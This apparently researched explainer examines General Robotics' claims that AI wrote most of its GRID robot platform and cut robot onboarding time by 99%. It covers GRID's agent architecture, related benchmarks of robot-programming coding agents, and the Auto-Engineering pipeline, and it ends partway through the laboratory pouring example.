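# General Robotics' claims that AI wrote 80% of its robot platform and cut robot training time by 99%

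## What did General Robotics announce, and who is behind it?

On 9 September 2026 General Robotics, a startup in Redmond, Washington, announced that its software could now do most of the engineering needed to put a robot to work. The software, a platform called GRID (General Robot Intelligence Development), lets customers build robot abilities and run them on machines from many manufacturers. General Robotics calls the new approach Auto-Engineering. It uses AI agents, which are language models that work toward a goal in steps by calling tools, writing code and reading the results. The agents take over jobs that the company's engineers used to do for each customer, from connecting a new robot to testing what it has learned.

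The same day, the technology writer John Koetsier reported in *Nvidia-Backed Robot Platform Says AI Wrote 80% Of Its Code*, a short summary of his own Forbes article, that AI had written 80% of GRID's code and that the platform cut robot training time by 99%.

General Robotics (2026) published the times behind the 99% claim in a press release. They cover four kinds of work: robot onboarding (connecting, configuring and calibrating a new robot so that GRID can control it), model ingestion (adding a new AI model to the platform), skill transfer (making an ability built for one kind of robot work on another) and creating new skills. Koetsier gives the figure as 99.7% under his headline and applies it to onboarding, which the company says now takes as little as two hours, down from one month.

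The 80% figure is not in the press release. Koetsier attributes it to General Robotics, so it is the company's own claim. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that interviewed the chief executive for its own story that day, did not print it. The figure is also missing from SiliconANGLE's *General Robotics’ GRID platform engineers itself, cutting robot setup to hours* (2026) and from *NVIDIA-Backed GRID* (Jungco, 2026), which the trade site eWeek published a day later. Jungco did caution that the time savings are the company's own numbers, with no independent benchmark behind them.

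### Why a new robot takes weeks of engineering

A new robot arm can do little more than repeat movements that someone has programmed into it. *Agentic Architectures for Robotics* (2025), a General Robotics paper on an earlier state of GRID, works through a small example of what else an arm needs. The robot was a UR5e, a six-jointed arm from Universal Robots, with a Robotiq gripper and a Zed stereo camera, which measures distance as well as colour. The task was to pick up a red apple and put it in a silver cup.

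The arm, the gripper and the camera come from three manufacturers. Each supplies its own software development kit, the code a program uses to send commands to the device or read its data. The kits follow different conventions and use different kinds of messages, so an engineer has to write code that joins them. Many engineers build on ROS, a free framework of shared robotics tools and standards that has nearly 1.3 million users, according to Washabaugh's *NVIDIA Isaac ROS 5.0 Advances Agentic, Open Source Robotics Development* (2026). ROS saves a good deal of work, but someone still has to find or write the right driver for every device and keep the versions compatible. The problem is greater in factories, because most run several brands of robot, according to The Next Web's *Accenture bets on General Robotics to unify factory AI across robot brands* (2026), and the manufacturers have strong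 reasons to keep customers on their own software.

The next step is calibration, which means measuring where everything is. The camera locates the apple relative to its lens, but the arm needs the position relative to its own base. Converting between the two requires knowing exactly where the camera sits and which way it points. If the recorded angle is off by one degree, an apple a metre away appears about 1.7 centimetres from its true place, which can be enough for a gripper finger to come down on top of it. There are many such constants. For a single arm playing tabletop games with cups and rings, *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) lists camera offsets, the height of the table, the shape of the gripper's pads, its widest and narrowest openings and the arm's home position. If someone knocks the camera, some of the measurements have to be redone.

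The robot still has to find the apple, which is the job of perception software. One neural network marks which pixels belong to the apple, and another generates a position and angle from which the gripper could close on it. Motion planning then computes a path for the six joints that keeps the elbow from hitting the table. In General Robotics' example, the grasp position alone was not enough. The working version moved the gripper to a point short of the apple, then moved in, then lifted. The company conceded that the result depended heavily on how good each component was.

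General Robotics calls each such piece a skill, meaning a bounded ability such as detecting an object, estimating distance or planning a grasp. A skill can be made of smaller skills, such as picking up the apple and placing it in the cup. Some skills carry over easily to another form factor, the kind of body a robot has, such as an arm, a humanoid, a quadruped, a wheeled robot or a drone. For example, an apple detector can work on almost any robot with a camera. But if engineers have tuned a grasp for a UR5e and its gripper, somebody normally has to rework or retrain it for a humanoid, whose hands and reach are different.

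The apple task needed no new training, because existing networks could already find the fruit and suggest a grasp. Pouring a liquid is harder, because nobody can easily write down the rule that connects the sight of the liquid to the tilt of the wrist. General Robotics chose it as a test for Auto-Engineering, with an arm tipping a test tube into a beaker. For a skill like this, engineers usually train a neural network, known as a policy, that turns what the robot senses into movements. They train it on recordings of a person steering the robot by remote control (teleoperation), or they let the robot try many times and reward the attempts that succeed. Such recordings are scarce. *GRID* (Vemprala, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the company's first paper on the platform, pointed out that robotics has no store of data on the scale of the internet text available to language models, and that collecting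 data with real robots is expensive.

Engineers usually get around the shortage with simulation. A simulator is a program that computes how a virtual copy of the robot and its surroundings would move under the laws of physics, and what a virtual camera would see. The virtual arm can drop ten thousand apples overnight without breaking anything, and engineers can see how a skill goes wrong before they test it on a heavy machine near people. But the copy is never exact. Real apples slip in ways that virtual ones do not, light glares off the silver cup, and liquids splash. Roboticists call the resulting difference in performance the sim-to-real gap. Because of it, a skill that succeeds on nearly every virtual attempt may still fail on the physical arm, so an engineer ends up back beside the robot, watching it fail and making adjustments.

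Until recently General Robotics paid people to do much of this at customers' sites. Its *Forward deployed engineer (Robotics)* (2026), a job advert from February 2026, describes a role setting up customers' robots on GRID, installing AI models on them, leading field tests, diagnosing faults and designing ways to collect data for further training. Applicants needed a master's degree, finished or under way, or equivalent experience, plus at least two years' work with robotics or machine-learning algorithms. They also had to be willing to travel up to half the time. Less than seven months later Ashish Kapoor, the chief executive, told GeekWire that the old way had taken "a team of experts" and was "clearly very expensive". The advert shows that onboarding was still skilled manual work as late as this spring, though it cannot confirm that the process used to take a month.

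### From drones to every kind of robot

Kapoor spent 17 years at Microsoft, where he created AirSim, an open-source drone simulator. His last role there was general manager of the autonomous systems and robotics research group. Sai Vemprala, now General Robotics' chief technology officer, and Shuhang Chen came from the same group. Their company grew out of an idea that Microsoft's researchers had already tried. Microsoft Research's *ChatGPT for Robotics* (February 2023) described using ChatGPT to control robot arms, drones and home assistant robots through ordinary language.

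The founders set up their company the same year under the name Scaled Foundations. *‘ChatGPT for robots’* (Bek, 2023) reported the launch in GeekWire that September, when the company had five employees and worked mainly on drones. A month later, Vemprala and colleagues described the first version of GRID, which also focused on drones. They built its simulator, AirGen, on top of AirSim, and all their demonstrations involved aerial robots.

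The company took the name General Robotics in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE, and by that autumn it had moved well beyond drones. *Agentic Architectures for Robotics* covers tests on two arms, a drone, a quadruped and a humanoid. By April 2026 The Next Web put the number of robots that GRID supported at more than 40. (Accounts of the founding differ slightly. GeekWire and SiliconANGLE name Kapoor, Vemprala and Chen, while the venture firm Bee Partners' *General Robotics* page names Kapoor and Dinesh Narayanan, one of the five authors of the 2023 GRID paper.)

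General Robotics is still a small firm. Consulting.us' *Accenture invests in General Robotics to advance physical AI in manufacturing* (2026) counted 36 employees on LinkedIn in April, and GeekWire reported about 50 in September, most of them engineers. Kapoor told GeekWire that the company had roughly a dozen customers and revenue in the millions of dollars. In April, The Next Web had noted that the company had published neither its revenue nor any numbers for deployment at scale.

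Most of the customers are anonymous. General Robotics describes them as "global top 5 companies" in car manufacturing, port operations, energy generation and food and drink, together with several government agencies. Because the carmaker is unnamed, outsiders cannot ask it whether its robots really took two hours to connect. Kapoor named one customer to GeekWire, the science and technology agency of Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, known as HTX. It had been working with General Robotics for about a year and a half, since long before the September announcement, so the relationship is little evidence of Auto-Engineering's speed. Two robot makers, Fanuc and Galaxea, supplied favourable quotations for the press release, but as partners, not buyers. General Robotics is an authorised system integrator for Fanuc, meaning it fits Fanuc's robots into other companies' operations.

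### What "Nvidia-backed" means

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, owns a stake in General Robotics. It invested in an April 2026 funding round led by the venture capital firm Construct Capital, alongside Khosla Ventures, Accenture Ventures and Valo Ventures. The companies did not disclose the terms, but PitchBook, which tracks private investment, put the round at $25 million. GeekWire reports that General Robotics has raised nearly $34 million since its founding. Nvidia's share of the round is not public, but with five named investors, it was probably a small sum by Nvidia's standards.

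Nvidia also backs Generalist AI, another startup building AI for robots, and was already an investor when that company raised $400 million in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026). Because Nvidia invests across the field, its backing is weak evidence about any one startup's product. Nothing in General Robotics' announcement suggests that Nvidia checked either the 80% or the 99% figure.

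Nvidia is also a supplier. General Robotics has built Nvidia's robot simulator, Isaac Sim, into GRID, as the consulting firm Accenture (2026) mentioned when it announced its own investment in April. Nvidia hosts a course on using the two together, *Develop, Simulate, and Deploy Robot Intelligence With General Robotics*, in which learners build a robot program on GRID, improve it in simulation and see it run on a real machine. General Robotics gets a mature simulator without having to write one, and Nvidia gets another reason for people to buy its chips.

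Nvidia also competes with General Robotics in several areas. It develops GR00T, a family of robot foundation models, each a single large neural network trained on large amounts of robot data to turn camera images and instructions into movements. General Robotics has argued since its first paper that using a single network to go directly from sensor data to motor commands is the wrong way to build a general robot, and it prefers to combine many smaller skills. Much more money has gone into the single-network approach. Physical Intelligence, a startup that builds such models, has raised more than $2 billion.

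Nvidia's tools overlap with GRID too. In March NVIDIA (2026) introduced Isaac Lab 3.0, software for training robots in simulation. It also listed Fanuc among the manufacturers building on its technology, so one of General Robotics' two showcase partners also works with Nvidia directly. On 22 September, thirteen days after the GRID announcement, Nvidia released Isaac ROS 5.0, a set of ROS packages. Washabaugh says it "helps humans and AI agents build robots together", which is close to the pitch for Auto-Engineering.

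The overlap grew in November, when Nvidia introduced its newest model, GR00T 2. Docca (2026) presented it in *Practice Makes Precise*, together with new simulation tools and workflows for AI agents. In *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 易 (2026) explains that a robot using GR00T 2 can learn a task from demonstrations by people or by other kinds of robot. General Robotics makes much the same promise for GRID's skill transfer. On 50 tasks that were new to the robot, the model succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstration and 95% of the time after five. Nvidia planned to publish the model's weights and code in December. General Robotics could then add GR00T 2 to GRID as it would any other model, but its customers could also download it directly.

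## How does GRID let an AI agent program a robot?

GRID gives a language model a catalogue of ready-made functions for controlling a robot. These functions drive the motors and work out which pixels show an apple, so the model doesn't have to. The model writes a program by choosing functions, putting them in order and adding any code needed between them. *Agentic Architectures for Robotics*, General Robotics' October 2025 paper, describes this design, and Auto-Engineering builds on it. The company mostly used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in its tests, but GRID can work with other language models.

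### Skills in the cloud and common robot commands

Most of the skills in the 2025 tests were neural networks that other research groups had published. OWLv2 finds objects in an image, Grounded SAM 2 marks the pixels that belong to an object, and ZoeDepth estimates distances from a single image. Moondream answers questions about an image in plain language. Contact-GraspNet suggests ways for a two-fingered gripper to grasp an object. A skill can also be conventional software, such as a motion planner.

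General Robotics runs these networks on cloud servers. A program sends an image to a server and gets an answer back in a fixed format, so the output of one skill can go straight into the next. The company chose the cloud because a computer small enough to fit on a robot can run only a few networks, and engineers have to shrink each one first. But the cloud adds delay, which the company measured from a PC in Seattle to a data centre in the western United States. With an Nvidia H100 chip in the data centre, labelling every part of an image took 0.12 seconds and answering a question with Moondream took 1.4 seconds. On an older T4 chip, Moondream took 3.5 seconds. Such delays are acceptable before an arm reaches for a cup but too long when a walking robot has to correct a stumble, so General Robotics leaves walking control on the robot itself.

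The other half of the catalogue consists of commands for the robots, with one set for each form factor. Every arm has a command to grasp at a given position and angle, every mobile robot has one to move to a given place, and any robot with a camera has one to take a picture. GRID translates each command into the manufacturer's own code, so a program can give the same order to a UR5 arm and a Franka arm, and can read a Zed camera in the same way as a RealSense. The commands also work in simulation, so an agent can try out a program there before running it on the robot. General Robotics expects only "limited" reuse between form factors.

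The company makes all this available to a language model through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic for connecting language models to other software. Each skill or command has an entry that describes its purpose, lists its inputs and outputs, and gives examples of its use.

### Calling tools or writing a program

An agent in GRID can call these functions one at a time, reading each result before it decides on the next call. General Robotics recommends this for jobs that break into familiar steps, such as detecting objects, choosing one and grasping it. The agent can also write a whole Python program, which then runs by itself. A program can repeat a step a hundred times, do geometry or keep count of what it has done. The company considers writing programs essential in robotics, because there are too many combinations of robot, task and surroundings for anyone to prepare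 a function for each.

Few researchers have directly compared agents that call tools with agents that write code. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of AI agents that write robot programs, describes some of the comparisons. In SO-101 Bench, one language model made 60 attempts with each method. It succeeded 21 times by calling tools and 40 times by writing code, though the two set-ups differed in other ways too. PyRUA-Lean gave both kinds of agent the same budget of model calls on 700 simulated tasks. The agent that wrote code succeeded on 71.7% and the one that called tools on 63.1%. On tasks where both succeeded, writing code cost less than half as much.

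A program written in advance can respond only to events that its author foresaw. In a test called URAI, programs of this kind succeeded 24% of the time, while agents that chose their next step after each tool call succeeded 56% of the time. In another system, VLCP, a model wrote a short control program and rewrote it at intervals during the task. VLCP succeeded in 35.1% of attempts, compared with 3.5% when the model wrote the program only once. An agent seems to do best when it writes code, observes what happens and changes the code. GRID allows this, but not every program in the 2025 paper worked that way.

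### Several agents and two kinds of memory

For harder tasks, GRID can divide the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. An orchestrator communicates with the user and tracks the job. A planning agent turns the request into a list of steps and must cite the documentation or example behind each one. A code-writing agent turns the plan into a program, and a critic checks the result and can send it back for another attempt. Because every agent's output must follow a fixed format, an engineer can trace a wrong movement to the line of code that caused it, and then to a step in the plan.

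The critic dates from the first version of GRID. In 2023 Vemprala and colleagues used one language model, the actor, to plan a drone's task and write the code. A second model, the critic, criticised the plan until neither model proposed further changes. The actor also received error messages and feedback from the simulator. The company's researchers reported that the arrangement reduced errors but gave no figures.

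GRID keeps two kinds of memory. Observational memory holds what a robot has seen. To test it, General Robotics drove a robot through an office and stored its camera images in a database. Each image had a written caption and an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its visual detail. When a user asked for a box labelled OXG, the agent found the right image and described a black shelf with bins of fruit and vegetables. The embeddings helped the agent find things that a caption would leave out. When given a stock photograph of a UR5 arm, the agent found an image with such an arm far in the background.

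Operational memory holds what the robot has done, including the functions it called, the code it ran and the results. It can also hold rules and manuals. General Robotics loaded the US regulations for small drones and asked the agent to approve a roof scan from 420 feet. The agent refused, citing the general limit of 400 feet, and added that the flight might be legal close to a tall enough building.

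### From the camera image to the cup

In the apple task from *Agentic Architectures for Robotics*, a user typed in plain English what the arm should do with the apple and the cup, and GRID returned a Python program. The program first takes two pictures with the Zed camera, an ordinary colour image and a depth image whose pixel values are distances in metres. It sends the colour image to Grounded SAM 2 with the words "red apple" and gets back a mask, the set of pixels the apple covers.

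The mask is flat, so the program still has to find the apple in space. For this it needs the distance image and the camera matrix, a small table of numbers that describes the lens. The basic formula is

X = (u − c) × Z / f

Here u is the pixel's column in the image, c is the column at the centre, Z is the distance in front of the camera and f is the focal length, measured in pixels. Suppose the focal length is 700 pixels, and the apple is 0.8 metres in front of the camera and appears 140 pixels to the right of the image's centre. Then it lies 140 × 0.8 / 700 = 0.16 metres to the right of the line the camera points along. The same calculation with rows instead of columns gives the height. Repeating it for every pixel in the mask produces a cloud of points in the shape of the apple's visible side.

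The grasp skill uses this information to propose positions and angles for the gripper. These are initially relative to the camera, and the calibration measurements convert them to be relative to the arm's base. The arm then approaches the apple, grips it and lifts it. A vision-language model, which handles images and text together, identifies where the apple should go. The arm carries the apple there and opens the gripper.

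General Robotics reported "reasonable" behaviour from the first program the agent wrote. The same combination of skills also picked up cans, other fruit and computer hard drives without new training. But the language model had finished its work before the arm moved, so if the apple had rolled away after the camera took its pictures, the gripper would have missed it.

The company dealt with this by saving the finished program as a new skill, which an agent could call step by step. When told to clean up a table, the agent used a vision-language model to identify what was on it, moved the objects to a bin one at a time and tried again whenever a detection or grasp failed. In another test, a soda can was on top of the silver cup. The agent identified the can from the scene description and planned to move it before picking up the cup.

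### Sixty seconds without a collision

The apple program only combined existing skills, but General Robotics also had an agent write a new skill for safe navigation. A simulated car with a single colour camera had to drive for 60 seconds without hitting anything. The agent had several networks that estimate depth from a photograph, and it could start the AirGen simulator, run its code there and read the results.

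The agent's first program sent each camera image to MiDaS, a network that produces a picture with higher values for nearer surfaces. If the highest value near the centre of the picture passed 200, the program assumed there was an obstacle. The car drove for the full 60 seconds, but the simulator recorded a collision. After reading the log, the agent suggested that the obstacle might have been off to one side, or that 200 might be the wrong threshold.

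The agent made the program examine a wider part of the picture and use the 90th percentile (the value that 90% of the pixels fall below) so that the decision did not depend on a single pixel. It also lowered the threshold to 100. The car crashed again. The logged values had stayed below 100 throughout, so the program had never registered a wall. The agent therefore moved the examined region higher in the picture, where walls were more likely to appear. On the next run, the car stopped in front of obstacles, turned right for a second, checked again and drove on when the way was clear.

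General Robotics says the agent continued until the car met the condition of 60 seconds without a collision. This is good debugging, and much of it depended on code the agent had written to record the pixel values. But a minute is a short test, and the agent adjusted its program in the same simulator used to test it. The company did not report running the finished skill on a physical robot.

### Taking GRID's skills away

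General Robotics also tested whether other coding agents, which write, run and repair software, needed GRID. It gave Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot a pick-and-place task for the UR5e. With GRID's commands and skills, all three produced a working program. Codex took one attempt, Claude Code two and Copilot three. Copilot also needed a person's help with a start-up problem.

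The company then removed the skills but left the commands, and all three agents failed. Claude Code's program searched for the largest patch of red, so it could not have told an apple from a tomato. Codex made up a position for the apple and did not use the camera. Copilot's program steered the arm towards the right colour but had no way to tell how far away the object was. In the last round, the company also removed GRID's commands, and the agents had to work from the manufacturers' documentation. Codex sent the arm a type of message it does not accept, and Copilot tried to control the arm's movement through Modbus, a protocol for simple input and output signals.

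General Robotics concluded that coding agents need the structure GRID provides. The evidence is thin because it comes from one task, which the company ran itself with 2025 models. Many of the missing skills were published networks that a human programmer could have downloaded and installed. The agents failed to do this, but newer ones might succeed.

For most of the paper's other robot tests, the company described what the robot did but not how often it succeeded. In one test, a Unitree G1 humanoid picked up a bag of crisps, looked for the nearest person and handed them the bag, but staff approved each step by hand because the G1 has no effective emergency stop.

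### What coding agents could do by late 2026

The first large benchmark of 2026, *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026), supported General Robotics' view. It tested 12 language models on seven simulated tasks, including stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one arm to another. The models did better when they had commands that performed larger parts of the job than when they had to build those parts themselves. In a single pass, none of them matched the programs of seven experienced roboticists, who had the same commands but could also test and debug.

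Fu and colleagues then built an agent that could revise its code after each step, read a description of what had changed in the scene and reuse functions from earlier successes. Using only low-level commands, it equalled or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. Those commands still included a segmentation network, so this agent had more help than the ones in General Robotics' test. The researchers also warned that large ready-made commands restrict what a program can do, because it can only combine actions that a designer thought of.

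By October, an AI agent had outperformed the human programs on the same seven tasks. In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, little more than a terminal, the robot's ordinary connection through ROS 2 (the current generation of ROS), some documentation and a few starter scripts. The agent succeeded in 99.0% of attempts, compared with an average of 82.6% for the human programs. Across the study's benchmarks, it wrote its own code for processing images and taking measurements in nearly 97% of episodes, and for controlling the motion in nearly 96%. Claude Code, Codex and Copilot had failed at these jobs a year earlier.

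The two tests are not directly comparable because Chu and colleagues used different tasks, worked entirely in simulation, and paused the simulator while the agent was processing. Their agent also did much worse in simulated kitchens, where it succeeded on 28.1% of unfamiliar multi-step tasks. Even so, General Robotics' finding that coding agents fail without a supplied library of skills no longer holds in general.

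Whether such a library helps now seems to depend on the model. Li and colleagues' Embodied Skill Bench offers agents 250 ready-made skills. On 100 simulated tasks, skills chosen from the library raised a weaker model's success rate from 11% to 63%. The strongest model succeeded on 92% of the tasks without the library, but on only 61% when limited to its skills. If this pattern holds for GRID, its library would be most valuable to customers with small or cheap language models, while those with the best models would gain more from letting the model write new code.

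Coding agents still often fail harder tests. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran eight agents in November on 456 simulated tasks, chosen after removing tasks that seemed easy. The best agent, Codex with GPT-6 Astra, solved 34% when it could use only the robot's sensors and usually could not restart. For 391 of the tasks, there was also a version with full access to the simulator and unlimited restarts. The agent solved 77% of these, compared with 30% of the same tasks in their ordinary version.

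Being able to restart accounted for more of this gap than knowing exactly where everything was. In a separate set of runs on these tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 28% to 45% when it could look up the exact state of every object, and to 53% when it could restart from saved points. An agent in GRID's simulator can restart any number of times, while on a real robot it usually has to continue from the state its last attempt left.

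The agents had particular trouble with precise movements. Across all eight agents, the failure rate for assembling parts rose from 34% with full access to 80% without it. In one attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to fit the front guard of a fan at an angle of more than 36 degrees, when the part allowed an error of 5 degrees.

Wang and colleagues also found that an AI agent's performance can depend a good deal on its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory, limits and feedback. GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of the tasks in Codex but only 22% in Claude Code. GRID is a harness, so its quality could make a real difference to customers, but General Robotics has not published a comparison of harnesses using current models.

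Results on physical arms are better than these figures might suggest, although the tasks are simpler. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) describes AMP1, a system in which Claude Opus 5.5 controls an arm by writing Python over several turns, with no ready-made skills for grasping or placing. Li and colleagues report that it succeeded in 104 of 108 trials across twelve tasks with a physical arm, or 94 if trials with an emergency stop after a collision count as failures. In one simulated episode, it put a banana in a bowl in eight turns. It built a geometric model of the banana from the camera's measurements, planned a grasp, previewed the movement and checked the outcome before going on.

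Another system in their survey, ACE-CaP-0, used an agent to develop programs on real arms. The programs then ran without the agent and succeeded in 221 of 240 trials across eight tasks. But a program for plugging in a charger, which the agent developed purely in simulation, failed every trial on the real arm because it could not grasp the plug. The navigation skill in General Robotics' paper also came purely from simulation, so its success there is weak evidence that it would work on a physical robot.

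### Separate skills or one large model

General Robotics and the developers of robot foundation models disagree about how robots should acquire general abilities. Physical Intelligence and Skild AI, another startup that builds such models, expect one network trained on broad data from many robots and tasks to cope with new situations better than a collection of separate parts. In language, a single large model has replaced separate programs for translation, summarising and many other tasks. Vemprala and colleagues acknowledged this precedent in 2023 but doubted that robotics would follow it. Besides the shortage of data, they pointed out that each kind of robot moves in its own way and that engineers already have reliable methods for problems such as following a path, so a single network would have to learn both again.

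The 2025 paper added several practical arguments. If GRID drops the apple, an engineer can check the mask, the distance image and the proposed grasp to find which was wrong, whereas a single network outputs only the finished movement. Engineers can replace GRID's segmentation network without retraining anything else, or use the same network on a drone. They can also train each part on the data that suits it, such as ordinary photographs for recognising an apple. These arguments are plausible, but General Robotics did not test GRID against a robot foundation model.

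Other researchers have run comparisons of this kind, though not with GRID. Many use LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks that changes familiar jobs to test whether a robot can adapt. For example, a model that has learned to put a moka pot on the stove may be told to put the frying pan there instead. On such altered tasks, π0.5, a 2025 model from Physical Intelligence, succeeded at most 1% of the time in the benchmark's original evaluation. ASPIRE, a system in which an agent writes programs and improves them through practice, reached 67%.

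Part of that gap came from a fault in the test. Li and colleagues explain that the benchmark's published code still gave the robot models the old instruction, so a model could follow its instruction correctly and still fail. With the right instruction, another team's version of π0.5 scored between 11% and 61%, depending on the group of tasks. Programs still led on average, but by much less than in the first results.

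In the physical trials of AMP1, AMP1 succeeded 104 times out of 108 and π0.5 succeeded 30 times. The test allowed only AMP1 to recover after a collision, but that explains just ten of its successes. The result strongly favors programs over one older robot model, but it supports GRID's design less clearly, because AMP1 succeeded without the library of skills that General Robotics considers necessary. The language model itself supplied much of AMP1's general ability.

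Large robot models do best on tasks similar to those they were trained on. On the easiest level of GemBench, which mainly moves familiar objects to new positions, a single trained model succeeded 94.3% of the time, compared with 68.7% for a related system with a planner and separate object recognition. On the benchmark's long tasks, the system with a planner did better, succeeding 17.4% of the time compared with 0.3% for the single model. The single model is also faster because it does not have to stop while a language model writes code. Fu and colleagues' agent took a median of 14 minutes per attempt on LIBERO-PRO.

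Some actions are very hard to write as code, which is another argument for learned movement. Gemini Robotics-ER, a Google model, scored 0% in 2025 when it tried to fold a dress by writing code. But this advantage may be shrinking. ASPIRE's success rate at fitting a nut onto a peg rose from 9% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% with Opus 5.5. The robot models are improving too, so comparisons with π0.5 and older models may underestimate what the best single networks can now do.

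The two approaches can also work together. In GRID, an agent can call a robot foundation model as a skill, giving it an instruction such as "pick up the cup". Similarly, the humanoid that fetched the crisps used a network trained to pick up objects, while the agent handled the search for a person. However, that network had learned only one kind of task, and the 2025 paper does not test an agent calling a general robot foundation model.

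Such combinations have often helped elsewhere. In SO-101 Bench, a robot model alone succeeded in 32 of 60 attempts, an agent writing code succeeded in 40, and an agent whose code used the robot model for grasping succeeded in 51. But joining skills can also cause failures, because one skill may leave the robot or the objects in a position that the next wasn't trained to handle. Li and colleagues describe a study of simulated household tasks in which one picking skill worked 96.5% of the time on its own. When an agent chained such skills into ten longer tasks, the robot completed an average of 19.5% of the planned steps.

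## What does Auto-Engineering add, and does the platform improve itself?

In the 2025 version of GRID, an AI agent started work on a robot that engineers had already connected, and in the simplest tests its job ended when its program ran. With Auto-Engineering, agents also set up the robot, investigate why a skill failed, and decide what to change.

### Four harnesses

Jungco, drawing on the Forbes article, lists four harnesses within GRID: robot configuration and calibration, simulation, skill creation, and real-world deployment and evaluation. Each equips an agent for one stage of the job. General Robotics' press release only outlines these stages, so some of what follows is inference from the 2025 paper and common robotics practice.

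Configuration and calibration start with a robot that GRID has never controlled, along with the manufacturer's software and manuals. The agent has to link GRID's standard commands to the manufacturer's own and work out where the cameras are. Calibration suits automation well because an arm can hold a printed pattern in front of a camera in twenty positions, and a program can then solve for the one camera position that fits all twenty images. This process produces a robot that responds to GRID's commands and a set of measurements to keep. Koetsier reports that GRID also finds and fixes calibration faults on its own. Somebody presumably still has to bolt down the arm and attach the pattern, but the company did not say which steps people do, or how accurate a calibration has to be before the agent moves on.

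The simulation harness takes a task and a model of the robot and builds a virtual workplace where a skill can fail without serious consequences. People taking NVIDIA's course on GRID start with a ready-made simulation that contains a robot, a sensor, an AI model and an environment. The agent in the 2025 paper could start a simulator and choose an environment. According to General Robotics, GRID now builds the environments too. The company does not explain in its press release how an agent checks that a virtual test tube is as slippery as a real one.

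To create a skill, the agent starts with a request and the simulated workplace. It works out which skills the task needs and picks a mix of neural networks and conventional methods to supply them. If something is missing from the catalogue, the agent writes code or trains a network to provide it. The output is a skill that has passed its tests in simulation. General Robotics did not disclose the training methods, the computing time or the success rate at which the agent stops.

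During deployment and evaluation, the finished skill runs on the physical robot. The agent monitors how it performs, diagnoses failures and decides what to change, and the work then returns to an earlier stage. This is probably the hardest part to automate, because a failure often appears long after the mistake that caused it.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, measured how much the form of the feedback matters. They gave a coding agent five simulated tasks and varied the reports it received after each failure. Its first programs succeeded 3% of the time. With a report on each attempt as a whole, the agent reached 25%, and with a report on every skill within the attempt, it reached 52%. One task was to hang up a wrench. The agent with the coarser reports kept rewriting the final reach, when the real error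 was an earlier wrong estimate of where the wrench's ring was. The more detailed reports exposed this, and success on that task was 90% instead of 7%. (More detail did not always help. At packing syringes, the coarser reports led to 90% success and the detailed ones to 50%.)

GRID's separate skills should make detailed reports easy to produce. But reports from a simulator can also include the wrench's exact position, which isn't available in a factory. The company did not explain who or what judges success on the real robot, or whether an engineer must approve a change before the robot tries it.

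### From a short video to a working robot

Koetsier and Jungco both report an example in which GRID used all of this together. Starting from a short clip, it reproduced the movement in a simulator, made its own training data there, taught the skill and installed it on a robot. Neither names the task. Several research groups published systems in 2026 that do something similar, so the sequence is possible, and their papers show what each step involves.

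The first step is to turn a video into a three-dimensional scene. In *Real2Gym*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent estimate the shape of the scene from the opening frame, separate the objects and fill in the surfaces the camera could not see. The agent then adjusted the virtual objects and camera until the simulated view matched the video. It also looked for the moments when contact changed, such as when a hand closed on a cup or the cup touched a shelf. Finally, it ran the whole motion in a physics simulator to check that the virtual robot could do the job.

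A robot can't simply copy the movements of a person's hand, because its own hand has a different size and different joints. In *Video2Sim2Real*, Oiu, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore concentrated on three moments: when the object starts to move, when it meets its target and when the hand lets go. Their software computed a suitable pose for the robot's hand at each moment and fitted the motion in between. The resulting movements succeeded in 91% of simulated runs across seven tasks, compared with 53% for the best rival method. *Dex-One2Many* (2026) describes a looser approach that keeps only the stages of the task from the video. A robot hand then learns its own way of completing them through trial and error in simulation.

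Generating training data mostly means varying the simulated conditions. A clip shows one cup in one place, but a simulator can move the cup, make it heavier or change the light. Ten positions, five weights and four kinds of lighting give 200 versions of the clip. Nobody knows the exact friction or weight in the real workplace, so the idea is to train a skill that works across a wide range of values and is therefore more likely to work with the true ones. Oiu and colleagues moved objects by up to 5 centimetres and turned them by up to 10 degrees. They also varied the objects' size, mass and friction, and how the robot's controls behaved. Ren and colleagues also changed backgrounds and lighting, and reran the task in each new version to check that it was still feasible.

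Oiu and colleagues then trained two networks. One learned by imitation to place the hand according to the object's position, and the other learned by trial and error to make small corrections with the fingers. On a real arm and hand, the skills succeeded in 67 of 70 trials. But the system needs a depth camera whose position relative to the table and robot is already known, so it could not learn from the kind of YouTube tutorial that Koetsier compares GRID's video to.

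Ren and colleagues used an ordinary uncalibrated video and didn't train a neural network. A Franka arm had failed every attempt to put a plate into a narrow shelf. They filmed a person doing it, then had their agent practise in a simulated copy of the scene, where it wrote code for each stage of the task. The agent failed in the first two rounds and found a reliable method in the third. The real arm then succeeded in every trial, but there were probably few of them, since the researchers' other tasks had only three trials each.

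GRID could be using either approach, or a mixture. Koetsier's wording suggests that it trains a neural network, since an agent that only writes code has little use for training data. There is no public information on whether the clip included depth, how many variations GRID generated, how often the finished skill worked or whether an engineer stepped in.

### Pouring from a test tube

General Robotics' press release gives the example of a robot pouring in a biology laboratory. The company says GRID handled the skill's full life cycle, from creation to evaluation on the real robot. In the GeekWire article *General Robotics, led by Microsoft vets, says its AI has cut robot setup*, Bishop (2026) adds that GRID worked through progressively harder versions of the task, and that diagnosed failures fed back into the process.

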